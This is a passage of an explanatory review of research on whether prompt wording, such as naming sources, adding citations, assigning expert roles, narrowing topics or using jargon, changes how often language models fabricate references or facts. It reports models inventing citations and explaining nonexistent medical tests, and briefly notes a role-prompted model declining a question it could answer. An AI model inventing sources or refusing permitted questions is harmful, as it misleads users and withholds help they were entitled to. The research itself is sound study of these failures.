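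The training started from Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from Meta. On Natural Questions, it raised the model's quoting from Wikipedia from 34.9% to 54.5%. The "using only" instruction raised it to only 36.2% and made the answers about 12% longer. Before training, the model's answer to a question about who had won the most MVP awards was LeBron James "with 4 championships", followed closely by Bill Russell with five MVP awards. After training, it gave the correct answer, Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, with six.

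Truthfulness also improved. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%. A model gets no credit on this measure for declining to answer, so the gain can't come from saying "I don't know" more often, although Zhang and colleagues think the trained model did so. Scores on four general tests fell by 0.7 to 1.6 points. The gain in truthfulness is better evidence for quoting than the hand check, because the researchers changed the model and then measured the result. But they changed it by training on thousands of examples, which increased quoting about 15 times as much as the instruction did.

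Developers also have reasons not to want more quotation. *ParaPO* (2025) describes training models to reproduce less of their training text, and lists privacy and copyright among the concerns.

Quotation alone doesn't tell a reader which document a statement came from. Khalifa and colleagues had studied this problem with fictitious biographies, and Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, studied it mostly with real documents from Wikipedia, scientific papers and the wider web. Putting a title at the end of each training document helped the model name the source of text it had memorized, but seldom helped when a question paraphrased a fact or combined several. The team therefore generated extra training text in which the model had to recall what a document said from its title, or the title from a fact.

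The extra text raised citation precision by up to 30.2 percentage points in two small models, compared with adding titles alone. The software allowed only titles from the collection, so the models could cite the wrong document but could not invent one. The first form of training, from title to content, teaches a model to recall what a named source contains, a skill that "according to" prompts rely on. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a much stronger model without this training, answered more questions correctly but cited less reliably than the small models that had it.

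### Tests on newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the Wikipedia experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026. Zhang and colleagues reran the instruction on a model from 2023. Newer models contain more knowledge and follow instructions more closely, so they may well quote more when given the instruction. It is unclear whether it makes their answers more accurate.

*Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* comes closest to testing this. It includes a test of MedGemma 1.5, a medical model from Google, on 30 cases for which US and non-US guidelines differ. When the prompt didn't name a guideline, the model's answers matched the US recommendation in 19 cases and the non-US one in none. When the prompt, in English, told the model to follow the US guideline by name, it did so correctly in 15 cases. When the prompt named the non-US guideline,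 it did so in one. Naming the guideline therefore changed very little, and accuracy on the US guideline fell slightly. Other models in the study, from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Mistral, were more accurate when given the guideline as a PDF, which they followed in 87% to 95% of cases.

Even a genuine quotation can fail to support the claim next to it. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), small OpenAI models gave quotes as support for clinical claims, and software confirmed that the quotes were word for word. Another language model then judged whether the quotes supported the claims. By a strict standard, they supported 36.2% of the claims by GPT-4.1-mini, 79.0% of those by GPT-5-mini and 62.4% of those by GPT-5.4-mini. By a lenient standard, they supported at least 87.4% of each model's claims. The gap suggests that many of the quotes were relevant but supported only part of the claim.

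### Attaching a source to a claim

The question "According to the Cochrane Library, do vitamin D supplements prevent fractures?" names a source without suggesting an answer. People also write prompts that attribute an answer to a source, such as "According to a Cochrane review, vitamin D supplements prevent fractures". The claim or the citation may be wrong, so the model has to assess both.

In *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*, Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) gave three models false claims with and without an invented attribution, such as "Experts at PopCulture.com claim that The Backstreet Boys formed in 1998." The hallucination rate of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rose from 24.0% without a source to 61.0% with one that suited the subject and 63.6% with a random one. Two older open models also did worse with a source,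 by 8 to 19 points. These figures depend on labels from GPT-4.1, which was right only 75.2% of the time on a standard test of spotting hallucinations. Every claim was false, so the experiment did not test how a citation affects a model's judgment of true claims.

A larger benchmark from June 2026, *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar), fills that gap. It uses about 110,000 claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine, about half of them true. Khurana and colleagues attached a real or an invented citation to each claim, in 40 formats, and also presented each claim without a citation. Three small models answered all 220,564 prompts that included citations, and four others answered a balanced subset of 15,000.

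A smaller language model, Qwen3-8B, judged whether each response contained a hallucination. It received the correct label for the claim, so it didn't have to rely on its own knowledge. The hallucination rate is the share of responses it marked as hallucinated, excluding refusals, which made up less than 2% of all responses.

Averaged over true and false claims, a citation of either kind raised the hallucination rate in all seven models. The team put most weight on true claims with invented citations:

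| Model | True claims: rise with an invented citation (points) | False claims: hallucination rate with an invented citation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.3 | lower |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 19.6 | lower |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 | lower |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10.2 | higher |
| Phi-4 Mini | 3.8 | higher |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.7 | higher |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.2 | no clear change |

The average rise on true claims is about 11 points. Khurana and colleagues describe this combination as the worst in every model, but in their own figures two models, Gemma 3 4B and DeepSeek V3.2, hallucinated more often on false claims with no citation.

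Khurana and colleagues interpret the results as a failure of reasoning "under authority pressure". That fits the models that did worse on false claims, since a model that defers to sources would accept a false claim attributed to one. It is a poor fit for Llama, GPT and Claude, the top three rows of the table. Deference should also make a model more likely to accept true claims, and so more accurate on them. These three instead became worse on true claims and better on false ones, as one would expect if a citation made them more likely to reject any claim. A model that rejected every claim would get all the false ones right and all the true ones wrong. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate fell by 6.5 points on false claims and rose by 15.0 on true ones, a net rise of about four points if the two are equally common.

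Some of that suspicion may have been justified. If a model replies that it knows of no such paper and doubts a true claim, it is right about the paper and wrong about the claim, but the judge gives each response a single yes-or-no label and can't look up whether a source exists. This problem is probably worst for general knowledge, where the rates for true claims with invented citations reached 77% or more in Llama and Claude. Even the "real" citations there came from unrelated papers in science, law and medicine, because the claims were based on Wikipedia and had no academic citations of their own.

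The format of the citation also mattered. Opening with "According to [source]" was the riskiest or second riskiest format in five of the seven models. Giving only an author's name and a year was the safest in six, and sometimes brought the hallucination rate below the rate with no citation. The journal's prestige made no consistent difference, which is some evidence against the idea that famous names are especially misleading. However, the benchmark had too few refusals to show whether famous names make models less likely to decline.

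The field of the cited source made a large difference for legal claims. DeepSeek V3.2 hallucinated on 35.7% of legal claims when the citation came from another field, compared with 7.0% when the citation was also legal. Khurana and colleagues suggest that case names and formal legal references signal specialized text and make the models apply a stricter standard of evidence.

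## Does narrowing the subject or assigning an expert role reduce invention?

A user can also limit the subject of a request without naming a source. This might reduce invention because it leaves less room for misunderstanding. For example, "How does a depression form?" could be about weather or mental illness, and naming the field shows which is meant. But narrowing the subject might also increase invention, because the model may have learned less about the narrower subject.

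For references, the second consideration seems more important, because a vague request is easy to satisfy. If someone asks for 20 papers on depression, any 20 of many thousands will do, and the model can pick famous ones. If someone instead asks for 20 papers on apps for treating body dysmorphic disorder (a preoccupation with slight or imagined flaws in one's appearance) and the model can recall only 12, it has to distort or invent the other eight, or return a shorter list.

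### General and specialized reviews of the same disorder

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, compared broad and narrow requests within mental health. In June 2025 they told GPT-4o to act as an academic researcher and write a literature review of about 2,000 words, citing at least 20 peer-reviewed sources, preferably from the last ten years.

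The study covered three disorders that differ in how much people know and write about them: major depressive disorder the most, then binge eating disorder, then body dysmorphic disorder. Each disorder had two prompts, one for a general overview and one for the evidence on digital treatments. More than 100 trials have tested digital treatments for depression, about a dozen for binge eating disorder, and even fewer for body dysmorphic disorder.

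The six reviews contained 176 references. The team searched for each one in Google Scholar and other databases, and checked the journal's issues before calling a reference fabricated.

| Disorder | Fabricated, general review | Fabricated, specialized review | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 6% |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 28% |
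| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 29% |
| All | 17 of 102 (16.7%) | 18 of 74 (24.3%) | 19.9% |

The specialized reviews had a higher fabrication rate overall, but chance would produce a gap this large about one time in five (P = 0.21). Only binge eating disorder showed a significant difference (P = 0.01). For body dysmorphic disorder, the specialized review had a lower fabrication rate, though two more invented references would have reversed that. That review was also the only one with fewer than the 20 references requested. Perhaps the model stopped when it ran out of papers it had learned in training, which would mean it partly declined the request.

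The disorder mattered more than the type of review. GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on depression and nearly 30% on each of the other two disorders (P = 0.001).

Distortion was similarly uneven. Of the 141 references to real publications, 77 were correct in every detail. The general review had a higher share of fully correct references for depression (77% against 50%), while the specialized one had a higher share for body dysmorphic disorder (54% against 14%). Errors were most common in the identifiers. GPT-4o also attached 33 identifiers to invented papers, and 21 of them led to real but unrelated articles.

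A serious weakness is that GPT-4o wrote only one review per prompt. The statistical tests treat the 176 references as independent, but references in the same review come from one continuous piece of text, and a review that starts badly may go on badly. When observations come in groups of about m, and the members of a group resemble each other with correlation ρ, one divides the sample size by

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

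to find how many independent observations it is worth. Here m is about 29. If ρ were only 0.1, D would be 3.8 and the 176 references would be worth about 46 independent ones. The P-value for the difference between disorders would then rise from 0.001 to about 0.16.

Nobody knows the true ρ, because estimating it would require several reviews per prompt. The finding about familiarity is still believable, since Niimi also found that GPT-4.1 reproduced heavily cited papers more accurately. But the figures for single reviews, such as the 46%, could easily change on a second run.

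An older study covers all of economics, so its results depend less on the choice of a few topics. Buchanan, Hill and Shapoval (2024), in *ChatGPT Hallucinates Non-existent Citations*, wrote prompts from every topic in the *Journal of Economic Literature*'s classification system for economics papers. More than 30% of GPT-3.5's citations did not exist, and GPT-4 did only slightly better. Reliability fell as the prompts became more specific. Both models are long out of date, but this trend matches the overall result for mental health.

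One small result goes in the other direction. Linardon and colleagues cite a 2023 test by McGowan and colleagues of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. On a broad topic, hallucinations in schizophrenia, none of Bard's ten references was accurate, and several linked to unrelated papers. On a narrow one, the use of language software to assess suicidal behavior, all five references had the titles of real papers but the wrong authors. The errors were less serious on the narrow topic, but 15 references from one chatbot are weak evidence.

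### How much fabrication varies between fields

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models list references in 40 fields of computer science. They counted a reference as invalid if its title did not closely match that of any real work, and half of the about 332,000 references they checked were invalid. Averaged across the models, the share of invalid references ranged from 28.8% in "computation and language" to 80.2% in digital libraries. For the most reliable model, from DeepSeek, it ranged from 2.6% in computer vision to 52.5% in the catch-all category "other computer science".

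The prompts probably account for some of this spread. Each one named a field and asked for references related to a sample paper, so the field and the sample paper changed together. In networking, 73.4% of the references were invalid, and the real paper that the models listed most often was about green traffic engineering for satellite networks, which seems more likely to be the sample paper than a classic of the field. In "general literature", where only 31.5% were invalid, the most frequent real paper was a famous one on diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. A well-known sample paper may have made the task easy, regardless of the field named. In artificial intelligence, every reference from Grok 4 was invalid, and inspection showed that most combined parts of the sample papers.

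The team also tested lists of 10, 20 and 30 references and found that length had no consistent effect on the share that was invalid. This is a little surprising, because longer lists should contain a larger share of inventions if models first list the real papers they can recall best and invent references only when those run out. One explanation is that models mix real and invented references from the start.

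Fabrication can vary as much within a single medical specialty. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, studied neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with severe brain injuries, strokes and similar conditions. In March 2026 they asked GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4, with search turned off, for ten recent references on each of ten topics, and instructed them in the prompt not to fabricate. Two specialists, who did not know which model had written which reference, checked all 300 and found that 85 (28.3%) matched no publication and another 80 contained errors.

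The fabrication rate was 6.7% for managing blood pressure after a brain hemorrhage, a subject with large, well-known trials. It was 50% for monitoring the brain with several instruments at once, which has no large randomized trials. Seifi and Seyfi suggest that models invent more where evidence is thin or terminology is inconsistent, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the results and call it exploratory.

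The results for individual models are a reason for caution about blaming fabrication on thin evidence. If thin evidence were the main cause, the same topics would probably be hard for every model. But on dangerously high pressure inside the skull, GPT-5.3 invented seven of its ten references and Grok-4 invented none, even though Grok-4 was the worst model overall, with half of its references fabricated. Each model answered only once per topic, so some of the variation between topics is probably chance.

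Fabrication rates may differ less between broad disciplines than between narrow topics. In a comparison by Mugaanyi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 fabricated 27.3% of its references in the natural sciences and 23.4% in the humanities, a difference that was not significant. However, it got identifiers wrong more often in the humanities (89.4% against 61.8%).

### Changing the subject is not the same as naming the field

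Most of this evidence is about how common invented references are in different subjects. Someone who wants to know about body dysmorphic disorder can't ask about depression instead, but they can add a phrase such as "answer as a question of psychiatry". Linardon and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and Seifi and Seyfi all named the subject in every prompt. Without prompts that left it out for comparison, their results can't show whether naming the subject has any effect.

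A suitable test would ask a model the same question several times with the field name and several times without it, then count the inventions and the declined answers. There is little reason to expect a large effect for most questions, because their wording already makes the field clear, as "body dysmorphic disorder" does for psychiatry. Naming the field should help most with ambiguous questions, where it can keep the model from answering the wrong question. But an answer about weather fronts to someone who asked about mental illness may contain nothing invented, so preventing it may not reduce fabrication.

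### What expert roles do to accuracy

Researchers have made this kind of comparison for expert roles, also called personas. A role such as "You are a cardiologist" directs the model to a subject, as other field constraints do, but it also suggests a manner of speaking and a level of confidence.

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 roles, including 112 occupations, on open models from four families. The models answered 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in many subjects. No role significantly improved accuracy compared with having no role. Most made no significant difference, and some lowered accuracy. Roles that matched the field of the question did only slightly better than other roles.

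Choosing the best role separately for each question would have raised accuracy a good deal, but one would expect a gain like that largely from luck. With four options per question, even ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time. When the team tried to predict the best role in advance, their methods often did no better than picking one at random.

Assigning a role changes what a model writes more than rewording the prompt does. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave 162 personas to seven models and compared them with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". In every model and on every set of questions, the results varied more between personas than between paraphrases. Some of that variation was on questions about beliefs and values, where a different answer is not an error.

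*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence in favor of expert roles. It tested nine open models, the largest with about 70 billion parameters, on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Some roles were fixed for a whole task, such as "expert in biology". A language model wrote the others to suit each question, making them broad (an expert in history), focused (ancient history) or niche (Minoan civilization).

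Expert roles helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of role. Llama 3.1 70B did best, improving on 37% of the tasks and getting worse on none when given focused roles. With niche roles, Gemma 2 27B got worse on 22% of the tasks and improved on half as many. Across all the models, each step towards a more specialized role raised accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. The fixed roles, which are closest to what people usually write, brought no significant gain on average.

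This effect is real but small, and it may have little to do with expertise. The model that wrote the niche roles was given the question, so a role like "expert in the properties of the ceiling function" also identifies the problem's topic, which may serve as a hint to the answering model. Testing the same words as a plain topic label, without "you are an expert in", would separate the effect of the hint from that of the expert role.

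Luz de Araujo and colleagues also told the models irrelevant details about themselves, such as a name or favorite color, and in the worst cases accuracy fell by almost 30 points. On average, these details lowered accuracy while the question-specific expert roles raised it, so the content of a role seems to matter. But an improvement from one role on a few questions is very weak evidence that the role helps.

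Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that assigning an expert role lowered accuracy. They tested six open models, mostly of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Accuracy on MMLU was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with a minimal role such as "You are a mathematician", and 66.3% with a detailed description of about 150 tokens (roughly 100 words). They suggest that a role shifts the model toward following instructions, which interferes with recalling facts, but they did not test this explanation directly.

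The same roles had mixed effects on open-ended requests, which a language model graded out of ten. Long roles raised scores by 0.60 for science questions and by 0.65 for extracting information from a text, but lowered them by 0.65 for programming. Hu and colleagues say that the science role added no knowledge and led the model to structure its answers in a way that the grader scored higher. The long role for extraction also included an instruction never to fabricate information missing from the text, so its gain might come from that instruction and not from the job title.

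The two teams' results are hard to reconcile. Both tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, so the choice of models explains only part of the difference. Some of it may arise because Luz de Araujo and colleagues fitted their roles to the task or even to the question, whereas Hu and colleagues wrote theirs for the categories of the open-ended test, which match the subjects of MMLU only loosely. Neither result supports the idea that a short role makes a model much more accurate.

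### Answers that sound more expert

An expert role can make an answer look better without making it more accurate. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini 1,140 open questions and had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt had produced them. Some prompts had no role, some had a general one such as "You are an expert economist", and some had a more detailed role that software chose from a list of 38 to fit the question.

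| Average grade | No role | General expert role | Selected role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.054 | 4.052 | 4.005 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.638 | 3.823 | 3.923 |
| Clarity | 4.896 | 4.716 | 4.550 |

The general role left the accuracy grade unchanged. The answers seemed deeper but were less clear, with more technical terms and caveats. The selected roles produced substantially longer answers and received the highest grades for safety. They did best on requests for advice, especially in medicine and psychology. On requests for an explanation, such as how raising interest rates brings down inflation, the model did better with no role.

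The grader did not look anything up, so the accuracy grades are one model's impressions of another's answers, and the grader could easily miss a well-written invention. Longer answers may also contain more false claims. If one claim in ten is wrong, an answer with 10 claims contains one false claim on average. If assigning a role lengthens that answer to 15 claims at the same error rate, it contains 1.5 on average, written in more professional language. Xiao and colleagues did not count claims, so it is unknown whether this happened.

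None of the role experiments counted invented references, and a multiple-choice question gives a model no opportunity to invent one, so the evidence is only indirect. In every prompt, Linardon and colleagues assigned the model the role of an academic researcher, and Xu and colleagues that of a "senior academic research assistant". The models still fabricated about 20% and 50% of their references, respectively. The role did not prevent fabrication, but without a version of the prompts that left it out, we can't tell whether it reduced or increased fabrication.

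The experiments also don't cover how often models decline to answer, which a role might well affect. The role of a preschool student made Claude 3.5 Haiku decline a question it could answer. An expert role could make a model less likely to decline, since people expect a cardiologist to have an answer about the heart. That would increase fabrication on obscure questions that the model can't answer correctly. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by asking a model about drug trials that never took place, with and without the role, and counting how often it describes them anyway.

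### Telling the model to refuse other subjects

Developers who build a chatbot for one purpose often add a stricter instruction, such as "You are a tax adviser. Refuse any question that is not about tax." This might work better than a role alone, because a role does little to keep a model within its field. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave models the role of an expert in the task's own field, a related field or an unrelated one, such as history or law for mathematics problems. Across the tasks as a whole, the three kinds of expert mostly performed about equally well, although the researchers had expected worse results from a poor match. Each step towards a better match raised scores by only 0.2 points.

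The same team also stated the limits outright, telling the models that their performance should match the role's field and level of knowledge and that irrelevant details should not affect it. Across all nine models, this and two related methods weakened the advantage of expert roles. In the two largest models, the methods preserved that advantage and reduced the effect of irrelevant details, but they did not consistently make performance follow the role's field. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a test of refusal, but it is not very close, because the team asked the models to adjust their performance rather than decline to answer.

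Even perfect refusal would have a limited effect on fabrication. Let f be the share of questions outside the field, and let a and b be the fabrication rates for answers inside and outside it. Without the instruction, the overall rate is (1 − f)a + fb. With it, the model answers only questions inside the field, and the rate is a. The improvement is therefore

f(b − a)

which is positive only if the model invents more outside the field than inside it.

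Suppose that 20 of every 100 questions to the tax adviser are about something else, and that 20% of its answers on tax contain a fabrication. If the other questions concern obscure case law and the rate there is 50%, refusing them lowers the overall rate from 26% to 20%. If they are easy general-knowledge questions with a rate of 5%, refusing them raises the overall rate from 17% to 20%. The total number of fabrications falls in both cases, but in the second the model stops answering questions it was good at. The instruction does not reduce the 16 fabrications in answers about tax in either case.

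## Does specialised vocabulary in the prompt help or mislead?

Technical vocabulary can enter a prompt in several ways, with different effects. A user who wants to know whether vitamin D supplements prevent fractures in older people might use technical words instead of ordinary ones and ask whether "cholecalciferol supplementation" reduces "fragility fractures" in "geriatric patients". The user might also define a technical term, for instance by explaining that 25(OH)D is the form of vitamin D that blood tests usually measure. Or the user might misremember something and ask what a high "Harlow calciferol index" means for fracture risk, when no such index exists.

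Replacing ordinary words with technical ones could help by steering the model towards expert text. But technical words are seldom exact synonyms of ordinary ones. Cholecalciferol is only one form of vitamin D, and a fragility fracture is one that follows a minor fall, so using these terms narrows the question. Defining a term removes a possible misunderstanding. Invented terms are the most harmful, because the model can only explain them by making something up.

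### Replacing ordinary words with more specific ones

Schreiter (2024), in *Prompt Engineering*, tested whether more specific words make a model's answers more accurate. Software replaced a third, two-thirds or all of the replaceable nouns in each question with alternatives of low, intermediate or high specificity, and did the same with the verbs. Four models answered the altered questions: Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Large 2, IBM's Granite 13B and Google's Flan-T5-XL. The questions came from MMLU, GPQA (PhD-level science) and GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems).

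The specificity scores came from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns and verbs in trees, with general words at the top and specific ones further down. The score of a word is

S = d + log((1 + n) ÷ N) − log(l)

where d is the word's distance from the top of the tree, n is the number of more specific entries below it, N is the number of entries in the whole tree and l is the number of meanings the word has. A word deep in the tree with only one meaning therefore tends to score high. The middle term is odd, because it gives a word a higher score for having more subtypes. In Schreiter's example, replacing "dog" with "poodle" raised the average noun score of a prompt from 19.36 to 20.60.

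More specific words did not generally improve accuracy. For each model and question set, Schreiter correlated specificity with accuracy across ten versions of the questions, the original and nine altered ones. Only five of the 24 correlations were significant, and all five were negative. Three were for verbs in the arithmetic problems, with correlations of −0.78 for Flan-T5-XL, −0.87 for Mistral and −0.89 for Llama. About one in 24 tests would be significant by chance, and only the arithmetic results for Mistral and Llama meet a stricter threshold that corrects for this, a P-value below 0.05 ÷ 24, or about 0.002.

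Even this harm may come from changes in meaning rather than from specificity itself. Many of the software's replacements were broader or narrower terms, not synonyms, as "dog" is broader than "poodle". The software also had to identify which meaning a word had in the question, and it did so correctly 79% of the time in a check. A poor substitute for a verb could make an arithmetic problem unsolvable, because the verb often shows whether to add or subtract. Less specific words also did harm, and Mistral's accuracy fell most when they replaced all the replaceable nouns.

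Schreiter also reports an optimal range of specificity for nouns, from about 17.7 to 19.7. This range is a poor reason to adjust a prompt because it shows where the models gave the most correct answers, not where the largest share of their answers was correct. If most questions score about 18, most correct answers will come from questions with that score, even if specificity makes no difference. The range was nearly the same for all four models, as one would expect if it reflects the questions.

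These models date from 2024 or earlier. The experiment measured accuracy on questions with fixed answers, so it is only indirect evidence about fabrication. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that replacing words with synonyms improves a prompt.

### Technical wording and vagueness in 369,837 questions

In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) at the bank J.P. Morgan looked for patterns in a much larger set of questions. The 369,837 questions came from 13 public question sets such as TriviaQA and MMLU, although the team calls them "real-world queries". The team had each question reworded six times without changing its meaning, and GPT-4o answered every version. They classed a question as safe if none of the six answers was a hallucination, borderline if one to three were, and risky if four or more were.

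The team classified answers as hallucinations or not using a weighted score with a cutoff of 0.5. The score combined a language model's yes-or-no verdict (weight 0.6) with two measures of matching text (weights 0.3 and 0.1). The verdict alone is enough to pass the cutoff, and the two text measures together can't reach it, so the verdict determines every classification. "Hallucination" here therefore means roughly an answer that another model judged wrong, which is broader than fabrication.

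GPT-4o also labeled each question for features such as technical terminology or missing detail. The team then estimated an odds ratio for each feature, which measures how strongly the feature went with higher risk when the other features stayed the same. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 30% risk means odds of 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43. An odds ratio is the number by which a feature multiplies the odds. A ratio above 1 means higher risk, below 1 means lower risk, and exactly 1 means no association.

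About 31% of the questions were risky, so the last column of this table starts from a risk of 30% without the feature:

| Feature of the question | Odds ratio | A 30% risk becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of specificity | 2.38 | 51% |
| Several subordinate clauses | 1.76 | 43% |
| Contextual constraints (time, place, conditions) | 1.045 | 31% |
| Domain-specific wording | 1.003 | 30% |
| Answerability | 0.33 | 12% |

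Domain-specific wording made no significant difference, and the study was large enough to rule out all but a tiny average association (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio about 0.99 to 1.02). Opposite effects in different fields could still cancel out in the average. Watson and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the model's knowledge of the field, but they tested only GPT-4o, so they could not compare models.

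Schreiter scored how narrow each word was, whereas Watson and colleagues assessed lack of specificity by asking whether the question as a whole left its meaning open. Their example of a vague request is "Tell me about Tesla", which could refer to the company, its cars or its shares. Asking instead for the highlights of Tesla's earnings call for the last quarter of 2024 makes the meaning clear with hardly any technical vocabulary, while a prompt full of jargon can still be vague.

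All these figures are correlations, because nobody took a vague question, made it precise and compared the answers. Vague questions may differ from precise ones in other ways that make them hard. Answerability is the clearest example. GPT-4o labeled a question answerable if, among other things, it had one or a few answers that someone could verify in the material provided. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, 8% of questions were risky, compared with 44.5% of open questions without one. The odds ratios in the table don't adjust for this difference in format, so the passage may explain part of the 0.33 for answerability. Rewording an unanswerable question also doesn't make it answerable. Watson and colleagues warn against reading the association as causal.

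The result for contextual constraints is even less useful as a guide. They were associated with a slightly higher risk when other features were held fixed, but with a slightly lower risk in a simple correlation (−0.08). Watson and colleagues still advise users to add a time, place or name, based on the result for lack of specificity. This advice is sensible for an ambiguous question. But the result for contextual constraints can't be carried over to source constraints, because "in 1994" in a trivia question narrows the fact that the user wants, whereas "cite only papers since 2020" narrows the sources.

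Another feature, closer to a closed-book source constraint, was whether a question called for material the model didn't have, as in "refer to recent news". These questions were risky more often than others (a correlation of 0.15), but the association reversed when the analysis held other features fixed (an odds ratio of 0.94). The study therefore doesn't show whether asking a model to use a missing source makes its answers worse.

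### Putting definitions in the prompt

Acronyms are the clearest case for explaining vocabulary to a model. Engineers at Trane Technologies, a heating and cooling company, found that a model interpreted abbreviations such as AHU (air handling unit) and MAT (mixed air temperature) differently across sessions, and its diagnoses often referred to the wrong part of the system. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, tried to solve this by adding a glossary to the prompt.

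They wrote a 20-entry glossary and one query, containing 17 acronyms, about a fault in a building's heating and cooling system. GPT-5 answered the query 100 times with the glossary and 100 times without it. The same model compared each pair of answers, in no fixed order, for accuracy, clarity and directness, and gave an overall verdict. It judged the answer with the glossary better in 77 pairs, the same in 22 and worse in one.

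The 77% figure is the share of runs in which GPT-5 preferred the answer with the glossary. No engineer scored these answers against the true cause of the fault, so the figure does not show how many were correct or how much hallucinations fell. GPT-5's preference could reflect a clearer layout as much as fewer errors. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that a model may favor longer answers and its own style.

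Repeating a query 100 times gives a good estimate of how often the judge prefers the glossary for that query, but not for other queries. A query about another fault, or one whose acronyms the model already reads correctly, might give a very different result.

In the run where the glossary made the answer worse, the model spent more of its answer on definitions and less on what to do about the fault. To avoid unnecessary definitions, the team made a second version that selected only the terms in the query. It won six of ten comparisons and tied the other four. This win rate is lower than the earlier 77%, but if the true rate were still 77%, six or fewer wins would occur by chance about 18% of the time.

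Freeman and colleagues had more success when they added facts about each component, such as its type, its normal range and the parts it depends on. They tested this on another fault, giving the model a table of sensor readings with and without these facts. The judge preferred the version with the facts in all 100 runs. A human reviewer read 20 of them and agreed that the diagnoses were more useful, although the judge was more tolerant of wordiness. The two tests used different queries, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Still, it makes sense that facts would help more than definitions, because knowing what MAT stands for isn't enough to judge whether the reading is too high.

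A better test of glossaries would use many queries, engineers as judges and a third version of each query with the acronyms written out. If that version did as well as the one with a glossary, users could write out terms such as "mixed air temperature" instead of adding a glossary.

### How well models already know the terms

A definition can only correct a misunderstanding if the model would otherwise misread the term. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, September 2026) compared two small models on medical vocabulary: the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B and UltraMedical, a version of the same model with further training on medical text.

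The first test gave the models a term in a hospital note and asked them to choose its definition from five options. The wrong options defined other terms with similar meanings, which made the test fairly hard. Even with the surrounding note as a clue, the general model got only 76.1% right and the medical one 74.1%, a difference well within the margin of error. Larger models very probably do better, but a user of a small model has good reason to define unusual terms.

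In the second test, the models had to say whether a word was jargon in its context. For example, "tears" is an ordinary word that can also mean ruptures in a muscle. The general model scored 58.8% and the medical one 53.1%, where guessing would give 50%. The medical model was also overconfident. It made 368 errors on questions that the general model got right, and in 367 of them it labelled a word as jargon that the test counted as ordinary.

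However, those labels are questionable. All the words came from a collection of terms that experts had marked as difficult for people with little schooling. Software then moved some of them to the "ordinary" group because their medical definition was close to a non-medical dictionary entry. The prompt defined jargon as words that a layperson is unlikely to understand, so some of the medical model's supposed errors may have been correct. The first test is more trustworthy, and it suggests medical training did not improve the model's grasp of medical terms. Switching to a specialist model may therefore not be an adequate substitute for a definition.

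### Technical terms that refer to nothing

A definition can correct a model that misreads a real term. If the term refers to nothing, the only good response is to say so, but the wording of the question discourages this. For example, "What does a high Harlow calciferol index mean?" presupposes that the index exists. Watson and colleagues found that questions with presuppositions carried almost no extra risk (an odds ratio of 1.06), but nearly all kinds of questions contain presuppositions and most of these are true, so the result doesn't show how models handle false ones.

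Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested this directly in a study published in *Communications Medicine* in August 2025. They wrote 300 fictional patient cases (Medical Economics, 2025) and planted one made-up disease, symptom or test in each (Mount Sinai, *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*). The inventions included a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign" (HealthDay, *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*). Six models elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model, and often confidently explained conditions or treatments that do not exist.

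This is fabrication in the strict sense, triggered by a technical term in the prompt. The model made up a meaning for the term, which the user had named but not explained. Such answers could be harder to spot than invented references, because a reader who already believes in the test has no reason to look it up.

The scoping review *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* classes the experiment as unlike real-world use because it relies on intentional misrepresentation. This is a fair point about frequency, since doctors seldom invent diseases and the rates of 50% to 82% therefore don't show how often models mislead them in practice. But a false term can also get into a prompt by accident, through a typing error, a half-remembered name or an earlier chatbot answer, and the model then receives the same input as if the error were deliberate.

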